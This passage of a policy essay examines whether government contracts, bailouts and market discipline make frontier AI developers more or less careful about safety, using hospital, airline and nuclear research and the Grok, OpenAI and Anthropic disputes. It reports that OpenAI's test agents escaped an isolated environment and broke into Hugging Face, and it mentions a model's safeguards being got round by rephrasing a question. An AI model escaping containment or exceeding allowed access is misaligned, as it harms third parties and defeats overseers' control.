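Nobody assigned soft budgets to hospitals at random, so other differences could explain the result. A hospital funded by a generous local government may also have better-paid doctors or healthier patients. Ownership also complicates the comparison, because soft budget constraints are most common at public hospitals. When extra public money became available, government-owned hospitals responded differently from private ones, and *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* attributes the main difference to the government-owned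 hospitals' soft budget constraints. Private nonprofit hospitals responded to financial incentives just as strongly as for-profit ones.

Eggleston and Shen (2011), in *Soft budget constraints and ownership*, allowed for this by comparing types of owner after adjusting for how soft their constraints were. For-profit hospitals still dropped safety net services more often and had higher death rates. Eggleston and Shen think these hospitals cut costs in ways that damaged the kinds of quality a contract can't specify. An insurer paying for an operation, for example, can't easily specify how attentively a nurse should watch the patient afterwards. A government agency buying an AI model likewise can't specify how hard the developer's staff should look for dangers nobody has thought to list.

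Shen and Eggleston studied bailouts that cover a hospital's financial losses but don't protect it from lawsuits or the loss of its license if its negligence harms patients. Their results therefore support giving careful organizations enough money, but they aren't evidence that an organization stays careful when it expects to be protected from the consequences of harm it causes.

### Spare cash and protection from the consequences

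Most of these results are consistent with each other if spare cash and protection from the consequences of harm have opposite effects on safety. Spare cash lets a company pay for safety, while protection gives it less reason to. The struggling airlines and factories were short of cash. The new owners of the reactors had large operating profits and would lose them if a fault closed the plant.

A government contract can provide cash, protection or both. Suppose a developer is worth $600 million to its owners and a disaster would destroy all of that value. A $10 million round of testing would lower the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%, saving the owners $12 million on average. The owners want the tests, but the company has only $5 million in cash and can't raise more. In the table, an advance payment brings its cash to $15 million, and protection means a 50% chance that the government would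 save the company after a disaster and let the owners keep it.

| What the contract provides | Cash available | Average saving to owners from the tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $5 million | $12 million | The owners want the tests but can't pay for them |
| Cash only | $15 million | $12 million | The company runs the tests |
| Protection only | $5 million | $6 million | The owners don't want the tests and couldn't pay for them |
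| Cash and protection | $15 million | $6 million | The company could pay for the tests but doesn't run them |

The safety-spending model used earlier assumes that a company can always afford the precautions it wants, so it misses one way a contract can help, which is by relieving a shortage of cash. The model describes a well-funded developer better than one whose investors have stopped funding it.

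Whether the money comes as a loan or a subsidy may also matter. *Government Environmental Financial Assistance and Corporate Environmental Performance* finds that companies with larger government "green" loans later broke fewer environmental rules, but finds no such link for subsidies. The difference might arise because lenders usually check borrowers and expect repayment, although the government may have lent to companies that were already better run.

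Government contracts currently provide little of the largest AI developers' cash. However, even a small contract could protect a company if its managers took it as a sign that the government would not let the company fail. Government cash would matter much more in a slump, when investors refuse to provide money and managers look for costs to cut.

### Harm larger than the company's worth

A company has too little reason to prevent damage it could never pay for, even if it has ample cash and no hope of rescue. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes this case. A company is "judgment proof" if a court can order it to pay more than its assets and insurance would cover.

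Suppose the disaster in the example above would also do $5 billion of damage to other people. The tests would then prevent an average of $100 million of that damage. But if the tests cost $20 million instead of $10 million, the owners would refuse to pay for them, because the tests would save the owners only $12 million. The owners would also gain nothing from a precaution that halved the damage to other people, because they would lose the whole company either way.

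The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima was a disaster of this kind. In 2008 the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had received a calculation that a tsunami could exceed 15 meters, but it did not raise the plant's defenses in time. The government later estimated the cost of cleanup and compensation at about 21.5 trillion yen, several times the company's stock market value before the accident. Limited liability may not explain the company's failure to act sooner, because managers doubted the calculation, but shareholders stood to lose only a fraction of the damage. The state kept the company in business, partly so that it could keep paying victims, and took control of it in 2012. If an AI developer caused a disaster, its victims might also want it to survive so that it could compensate them.

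In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act further limits what reactor owners can lose. Heyes explains in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* that the act largely removes individual operators' liability for damage outside their plants. It covered both the reactors that were sold and those that weren't, so Hausman's comparison can't show whether it made owners less careful. But the limit on liability suggests that any financial motive owners had to be careful came mainly from fear of losing income in a shutdown.

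Courts can give lenders a reason to care about harm to outsiders. A 2008 ruling involving Apex Oil made it harder for companies to escape certain cleanup duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) found that bond prices then fell and loans became more expensive. The ruling gave lenders to companies near bankruptcy a reason to press for less pollution, whereas the lenders in the workplace study had pressed for lower costs. Whether market discipline improves safety depends on whether the people applying it also pay for the harm.

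Compulsory insurance is another way to make companies pay for more of the harm they might cause. Cohn and Deryugina cite a study by Boomhower in which insurance requirements led oil and gas companies to produce less and improved their environmental record. But Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such insurance tends to make companies more careful only if insurers can observe their level of care. If insurers charge careful and careless companies the same premium, the insurance pays for the damage and removes some of the reason to prevent it.

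### Inspectors and harms with no record

Financial pressure works best against accidents that people notice soon and can trace to the company. An airline can hardly hide a crash. A company that spills a hazardous substance into American waters has to report it and pay for the cleanup. Inspectors can order a nuclear plant to shut down over a small fault, costing its owner a lot of money long before anyone outside the plant is hurt.

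Frequent minor accidents also help outsiders judge a company. Rose suggests that the FAA had better information about the large airlines' risks because they flew more. At three accidents per million departures, an airline with 225,000 flights a year averages an accident about every 18 months, and an airline with 75,000 averages one about every four and a half years. If the smaller airline became twice as dangerous, it could take years for anyone to be sure.

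The worst harms from frontier AI would be much rarer, if they happen at all. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 4% chance. Their chances of getting through ten years without a disaster are then 82% and 66%. After ten such years, an insurer that initially thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless would be only 55% sure it was careful, and customers would learn no more than the insurer.

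AI developers have smaller incidents that outsiders can count. Counting them helps gauge the risk of a disaster only if the two have similar causes, as Hausman assumes for reactors. A fault that makes a chatbot give wrong answers may reveal little about whether a more capable model could help someone build a weapon. A developer could therefore fix the faults that annoy customers and still neglect a danger that has not yet occurred.

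Inspectors would then have to rely on tests and checks of the developer's procedures, which can miss important safety problems. Cohn and Wardlaw's study linked debt to more injuries, but they mention a small, older study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that companies short of money may cut the precautions that inspectors don't check.

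Some people at risk can also protect themselves more easily than others. Workers can ask for higher pay in a dangerous job, and passengers can choose another airline. Cohn and Deryugina point out that people who live near a polluting plant can't end their relationship with it so easily. Most people whom an AI disaster would harm might be in the same position. A large government customer could press the developer on their behalf if it were willing to stop buying before a disaster proved the developer careless.

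## How customers and governments have responded to AI developers' conduct

The US government has shown that it will stop buying from a leading AI developer even when no disaster has occurred. It cut off Anthropic in February 2026 because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Federal officials were more forgiving when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in 2025, and OpenAI expanded its federal business after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Customers, investors, courts and other governments could also have punished each of these developers.

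### Grok

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, and four days later it apologized and blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions that had been live for about 16 hours. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's output. On July 14 the Pentagon announced awards to xAI, Anthropic and Google.

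Officials had probably settled the award before the incident, so it is weak evidence of what they thought of xAI's conduct. They did, however, go ahead with the announcement on schedule after six days of terrible publicity. Favoritism toward Elon Musk, who controls xAI, is not an obvious explanation for the award, because President Trump had threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel in June.

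According to Wired, the General Services Administration was about to offer Grok to federal agencies that summer but dropped xAI after the Hitler posts. Wired later reported that the White House had told the agency to put Grok back on its list of approved products as soon as possible. In September the agency announced that other agencies could each use Grok until March 2027 for 42 cents.

If Wired's account is right, procurement staff punished xAI for its conduct and the White House reversed the punishment. Of the episodes described here, this is the closest to a rescue after harm. But xAI was charging each agency only 42 cents, so it regained an official endorsement and a chance of later sales but almost no revenue.

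The second incident began in late December 2025, when X users had Grok sexualize photographs of women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, California's attorney general on January 14, and the European Commission on January 26. xAI first limited the feature on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way.

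On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. In the same speech he said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", a reference to Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) records that in early March the government's personnel office removed Claude from its list of AI uses and added Grok. By May the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to use Grok in classified systems.

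A military buyer could reasonably reply that Grok's behavior on a public social network is weak evidence of how well it summarizes intelligence reports on a closed military network. But the incidents are relevant to whether xAI tests its products properly before release, which matters to any customer.

Investors did not visibly punish xAI. It announced $20 billion in new funding on January 6, 2026, although investors had presumably agreed to most of it before the scandal grew. xAI's valuation was $250 billion when it merged with SpaceX in February, up from $113 billion when it merged with X in March 2025. Musk controlled all the companies in both mergers, so neither price is good evidence of what outsiders thought.

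xAI therefore faced little financial punishment for government revenue to offset. The Pentagon's first commitment of $2 million was 0.01% of what private investors had just put into the company. The governments that seem to have changed xAI's behavior did so as regulators, by threatening to block or fine it.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

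OpenAI's customers had little direct reason to leave. The company said the incident did not affect customer data or the service, while Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its own customers' datasets. The harm fell mainly on people who had no OpenAI contract to cancel, and market discipline tends not to deter harm of that kind.

It is unclear whether OpenAI lost sales or value as a result. Overall revenue would be a poor guide, because AI companies have been growing so fast. Suppose a developer sells $2 billion a month, is growing by 5% a month, and loses 2% of its business because of an incident. Outsiders would still see its sales rise to about $2.06 billion the next month.

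The break-in did not keep OpenAI from seeking more federal business either. Two months later it announced the free licenses and half-price usage for public employees described earlier. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in early August that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that large technology companies were proposing ideas so that federal contracts would continue. This suggests the companies were not certain of keeping their federal customers. Because the measures were secret, though, private customers and insurers could not use them to judge which developers were careful.

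California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, customers and investors could not have reacted to the roughly two-thirds that were undisclosed.

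OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It had published its own account of the break-in in August, and said it was isolating its tests better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The financial threat depends on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading claim about safety, the penalty would be $5 billion. California courts have counted violations broadly before, and ordered Johnson &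 Johnson to pay $302 million over misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to stop them. That order might cost OpenAI more than the penalties if the company had to slow its research.

A federal agency can keep buying from a developer, but it can't make California drop its lawsuit. A developer that expects federal support after a disaster still has to consider 50 state attorneys general, private lawsuits and foreign regulators.

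### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The military's terms of use allowed work such as analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's approval. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest account of what followed, describes these limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used its models. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security risk, and gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks.

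In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and in January Hegseth ordered officials to include that right in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

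On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, and his department made the designation formal a few days later. Agencies including the State Department and the Treasury began removing Claude almost immediately.

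Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile because one treated Anthropic as dangerous and the other treated it as essential. In Kornai's account, an indispensable firm expects the state to keep it alive. Here, the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic's product gave officials a reason to consider seizing control of that product. Being indispensable may therefore do more to protect a developer's models than to protect its managers' freedom.

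The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also turned out to be limited. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude. If the department can mostly replace a leading model in less than four months, it has little reason to pay for a developer's survival just to avoid switching costs.

### The government's case

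The government held that elected leaders and the commanders under them should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that no supplier should have a veto. The manufacturer of a missile does not get to choose its targets. An AI developer could interfere more subtly, because it can train its own judgments into the model and the buyer can't easily check what the model will refuse to do.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. A commander could not sensibly depend on that arrangement during combat. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates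 uncertainty in operations that depend on it.

OpenAI's experience gives this some support. Hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It said the terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons too, but it accepted the Pentagon's wording about lawful purposes. The Pentagon could apparently accept similar limits if the law, rather than the supplier, defined them. Amodei, however, told Anthropic staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

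All this is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It is a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounting.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them publicly and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its designation letter, Michael had emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a draft contract.

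The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. On September 25, a panel ruled 2–1 for the government.

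The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The law before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The appeals court applied a 2018 law that refers to "any person" and includes manipulating a product to disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision, because Anthropic deliberately builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI.

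The judges interpreted some of the same events in opposite ways. Lin found only one incident of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and noted that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the limits barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way abroad. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a remark to a software supplier, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

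Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but they reject the government-wide order and the ban on unrelated business. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November.

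*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position. A developer that wants to keep its federal customers might now avoid writing any safety limits into its contracts.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

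Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other military-related clients. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

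Yet the company's annualized revenue rose throughout the dispute. The last figure below is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

| Date | Annualized revenue | Stage of the dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Negotiations with the Pentagon |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | Two weeks before the president's order |
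| March 2026 | $19 billion | Designation and lawsuits |
| April 6, 2026 | Over $30 billion | Eleven days after Lin blocked the measures |
| October 31, 2026 | About $81 billion | Five weeks after the appeals ruling |

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 36% a month in the six weeks before mid-February and by about 54% a month from then until early April. Other sales more than made up for any revenue it lost because of the order.

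This does not show that the company's forecast was wrong, because the forecast described what would happen if every measure stayed in force, and Lin blocked them after four weeks. Anthropic could also have grown faster without the dispute. If it had lost $3 billion of annualized revenue by October, it would otherwise have reached $84 billion, and nobody could detect that loss from the published figures. But the company had an interest in describing large losses to a judge deciding whether to protect it.

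Some consumers took Anthropic's side. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* reports that the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295% in a day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, while downloads of Claude rose by 51% that weekend. These percentages don't measure how many customers switched. If one user in a thousand normally removes the app on a given day, an increase of 295% means about four in a thousand. Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl earlier that month, so the dispute may not explain all of the interest in Claude.

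Most of the growth came from businesses, and Quartz attributes much of it to Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled between February and April, to over 1,000. These customers probably bought Claude mainly because it was good at the work, so the sales figures are only weak evidence that the market rewards caution, but better evidence that the government's hostility did not drive away most large customers.

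Investors also kept backing Anthropic, whose valuation rose from $380 billion in February to close to $1 trillion by June.

The government took a more damaging measure against Anthropic that month. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells competing models, reportedly told the White House that its researchers had got the new Fable 5 model to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. The Commerce Department then imposed the export restrictions described earlier, which barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that rival models could reveal the same information. Dozens of security executives signed a letter saying that the ability was normal in any model that writes secure code.

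That order took a product away from private customers as well as public ones, so it threatened many times the revenue that the government itself provided. Officials said they were responding to a possible danger from the model, which was not the stated purpose of the February order. Roytburg quotes an analyst, David Linthicum, who thought that developers such as OpenAI might hesitate before their next release for fear of the same treatment. That fear could lead them to test more carefully, or just to stay on better terms with officials.

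### The request for low refusal rates

While pressing Anthropic, the Pentagon was negotiating with OpenAI and proposed the "minimal refusal rates" clause mentioned earlier. The clause is in a document labeled the third modification of OpenAI's contract. Biddle reports that both sides signed a separate page on February 6 recording OpenAI's agreement to a modification with the same number.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the signed version contained the clause. None of the documents the government released is marked as a draft, but a Pentagon official suggested that someone had mixed up the files. Outsiders can't settle the question without the complete signed text.

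Customers can have good reason to want fewer refusals, because models often refuse reasonable requests, as staff at the Centers for Disease Control found. But a single refusal rate doesn't separate mistaken refusals from justified ones. Suppose military staff make 1,000 requests, of which a model should refuse 20. If it refuses 18 of those and mistakenly refuses 30 others, its refusal rate is 4.8%. Eliminating the mistaken refusals would reduce the rate to 1.8%. To reach zero, the model would have to comply with every request, including those that would break the law or the military's own rules.

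A buyer could avoid this by measuring the two kinds of refusal separately. Otherwise the developer gains nothing under the contract by keeping the justified refusals, and it may lose the customer to a rival that drops them.

### Protection, discipline or neither

xAI's Grok is the best evidence that government demand protects careless companies. Officials kept adopting Grok after two scandals, and the White House apparently overruled the one agency that had hesitated. The government protected xAI more by approving its product than by paying for it. Managers at xAI could still have concluded that they would keep their federal customers despite offensive or harmful output, as Boeing kept its military orders after the 737 MAX crashes.

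The contrast with Anthropic supports a different reading, in which the government penalizes developers for being unhelpful rather than unsafe. Anthropic lost its federal customers within days for refusing a contract term, while OpenAI was offering agencies cheaper access two months after its agents attacked another company. In the safety model used earlier, a customer that leaves because a developer is too cautious makes safety more expensive, just as a rival that takes its sales during a delay does. Government demand of this kind could make a developer less careful even if its owners were sure that nobody would rescue it.

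But "unhelpful" may not quite describe what the government punished. Lin concluded that officials were reacting to Anthropic's public criticism and would probably have made a deal with it quietly afterwards. In April, Anthropic executives were already discussing cooperation on the Mythos model with the White House, and some agencies had reportedly begun to use it. Unhelpfulness doesn't explain the June export restrictions well either, because the government acted against a supposed flaw in the model's safeguards, whether or not it judged the danger correctly.

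A third possibility is that state demand is too small and unreliable to protect or discipline developers. This fits the evidence best for purchases alone. xAI raised 10,000 times as much from investors as the Pentagon first committed, and Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold between February and October despite the loss of military work. A board that looked only at the money would have little reason to let federal customers influence its safety decisions. But the government's other powers are much greater than its buying power. It can tell contractors not to deal with a company, restrict exports or endorse a product, so managers may care about keeping officials friendly.

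Three cases can't establish which reading is right. They are famous because something dramatic happened, and they leave out any developer that quietly lost a contract over poor testing or accepted the Pentagon's terms. The companies also differ in more than how careful they are. Musk has his own relationship with the president, OpenAI has far more consumers than the others, and Anthropic argued with officials in public. All the federal decisions came from one administration, and a different one might have dropped Grok and kept Claude.

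Offensive posts, altered photographs and a break-in at another company are serious harms, but none resembles a disaster large enough to close a developer. All three companies could still raise or earn billions of dollars privately, so no official had to decide whether to pay for a rescue.

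## What would happen if a frontier developer ran out of money

Anthropic could cover ordinary losses for years without new investors, while OpenAI needs new money regularly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. At its third-quarter rate of loss, that money would last more than 50 years. A fall in revenue is a bigger danger, because Anthropic would still owe for the computing power it has promised to buy. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put its future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion.

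OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026, or almost $4 billion a month, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that by early December OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion of a planned $20 billion and postponed its stock market listing to 2027. At the expected monthly rate, $11 billion would last about three months, though OpenAI also had money from earlier rounds.

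### From new investors to nationalization

The table lists what could happen to a developer that ran short, starting with the least drastic option.

| Route | Who loses money | Who gets the models, staff and computing power | Who decides on safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New private money | Existing shareholders, whose share shrinks | The developer keeps them | The developer, under pressure from new investors |
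| Sale to a large technology company | Shareholders, if the price is low | The buyer, apart from staff who leave | The buyer |
| Bankruptcy | Shareholders first, then suppliers and lenders without security | The best bidder gets the models; staff can go anywhere; landlords take back unused data centers | Managers and creditors, then the buyer |
| Government rescue | Taxpayers, if it goes wrong; others depending on the terms | The developer usually keeps them | The developer, within the state's conditions |
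| Nationalization | Shareholders, and taxpayers if losses continue | The state, if staff agree to stay | A public agency |

**New private money.** Suppose investors once valued a developer at $800 billion and now offer $40 billion for a fifth of it. The old shareholders keep four-fifths, worth $160 billion. They have lost most of their money, but the company survives.

Suppliers may help before new investors do. A developer might owe $10 billion a year to a cloud company that has built a data center for it. If other tenants would pay only $6 billion, the cloud company is better off accepting $7 billion from the developer than evicting it. The bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model makes the same calculation, so a developer can have a soft budget constraint without help from the state.

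A developer that was running out of money could seek a buyer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a developer that had raised $1.3 billion the year before. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models, and Inflection continued as a smaller business. xAI also stopped being an independent company when it merged with SpaceX. Few companies could afford to buy OpenAI or Anthropic, and competition authorities might object to those that could, although American antitrust law makes some allowance for a failing company that has no other buyer.

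The founders of a developer can demand promises about safety while they still control the sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic will generally choose most of the board. A merger normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so either group could hold out for a buyer that agreed to continue the safety work.

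Such promises may not last. When Google bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly got it to agree that the military would not use their technology. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and five months later it received one of the Pentagon's four AI agreements.

An American company in bankruptcy can keep operating under a judge's supervision while it reduces its debts or sells its assets. Suppose a developer owes $20 billion to lenders with a claim on particular assets and $160 billion to other creditors, and its assets sell for $60 billion. The first group is repaid in full, the second gets 25 cents on the dollar, and shareholders get nothing.

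The developer can also cancel leases it no longer wants. The landlord then joins the second group with a claim for lost rent. For real estate, the law generally limits that claim to between one and three years' rent. Bankruptcy could therefore erase much of a $417 billion lease bill, and the companies that built the data centers would bear the loss.

A company that bought a bankrupt developer's assets would get the models but not the staff, who would hold worthless shares in the old company and might leave within days. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, almost all of the company's employees said they would move to Microsoft (Albergotti, 2025, *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*). Safety work has little protection in bankruptcy, because the process exists to repay creditors and a published safety policy is not a debt. The buyer would have to obey safety laws but could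 drop any safety measures the old company had taken voluntarily.

The government could rescue the developer by lending it money, guaranteeing its loans or paying for services in advance. A large rescue would probably need a vote in Congress, as Lockheed's did. The government could also combine a rescue with bankruptcy. In 2009 it financed General Motors' bankruptcy, and a new company took over the factories and brands worth keeping. The government had already forced out the chief executive, and the old shareholders got nothing. The Treasury put in about $50 billion, received about 61% of the new company and eventually lost about $11 billion.

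The conditions of a rescue may protect the government better than everyone else. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares public money for AI with the land and loans that Congress gave to railroads in the 19th century. In return, the government got low rates for its own freight, while farmers in towns served by only one railroad had to pay whatever it charged. A rescue could similarly guarantee government agencies access to a model without making the model safer for other people.

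**Nationalization.** *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes that the government take over both companies if investors abandon them. Research would move to public laboratories overseen by Congress, and local or regional bodies would run the data centers like water or electricity utilities. Executives and investors would get no payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

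Supporters of a public lab argue that frontier AI products are useful even if nobody can make a profit from them. Models lose their value within months, open competitors are close behind, and customers are learning to spend less. A public lab would not need to promise investors a return, so it could spend longer on testing and share its results.

The main practical difficulty in a government takeover would be keeping staff, since a rival could offer them several times a civil service salary. Even if the bankrupt company's shares were worth nothing, its lenders would have claims on the models and equipment, so the government would have to compensate them or outbid other buyers. The government would also own a product that it is supposed to regulate. The administration that cut off Anthropic over two limits on military use would presumably have removed both if it had owned the company.

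Owners who expected to get nothing would try hard to sell first. The proposal would therefore create little moral hazard, but the government might get only the developers nobody else wanted.

### The "backstop" remark

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's spending on computing power. She described a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". Critics took this as a request for a bailout, and she then said she had only meant that government and industry should both play their part.

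Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he added. He still favored loan guarantees for American chip factories, which would help OpenAI indirectly.

Altman had recently told the economist Tyler Cowen that the federal government is "kind of the insurer of the last resort" once something gets big enough. In November he explained that he meant catastrophes, such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, not saving a company from its debts. The distinction is reasonable, but the catastrophe case matters more for safety.

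David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place." Officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was "not on the table" (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

These denials, like the Hungarian officials' promises to stop covering losses, are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis. Still, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay written a few weeks later, Leicht argues that the episode made a bailout less likely, because the administration had committed itself in public and critics were now watching for one.

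### OpenAI's offer of shares

By the following summer the discussion had moved from guarantees to ownership. In June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the public could become partners in the AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared this idea with the views of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. CNN's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026) valued the stake at about $42.6 billion. Altman and his colleagues suggested that the other leading American developers also give 5%, and that the shares go into a fund like the one that invests Alaska's oil wealth. The plan might need an act of Congress. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not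 Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

OpenAI had reasons to make the offer that were unrelated to a rescue. The administration had just persuaded OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 and had lifted its export restrictions on Anthropic only that week. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) noted that the shares could improve OpenAI's relations with officials. Giving shares away would also have brought in no cash to pay OpenAI's bills.

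Trump ruled out nationalizing the developers in an interview with TIME published on October 1. When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in these companies, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Two companies then announced plans to share their wealth without involving the government. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic Commits 5% of its Stock to a New 'Public Benefit' Fund* (2026) that Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a fund within the company. Elon Musk pledged SpaceX shares to every American child, as Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin reported the next day in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (2026). Neither plan would expose the Treasury to a direct loss if the company failed.

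### What a government stake would change

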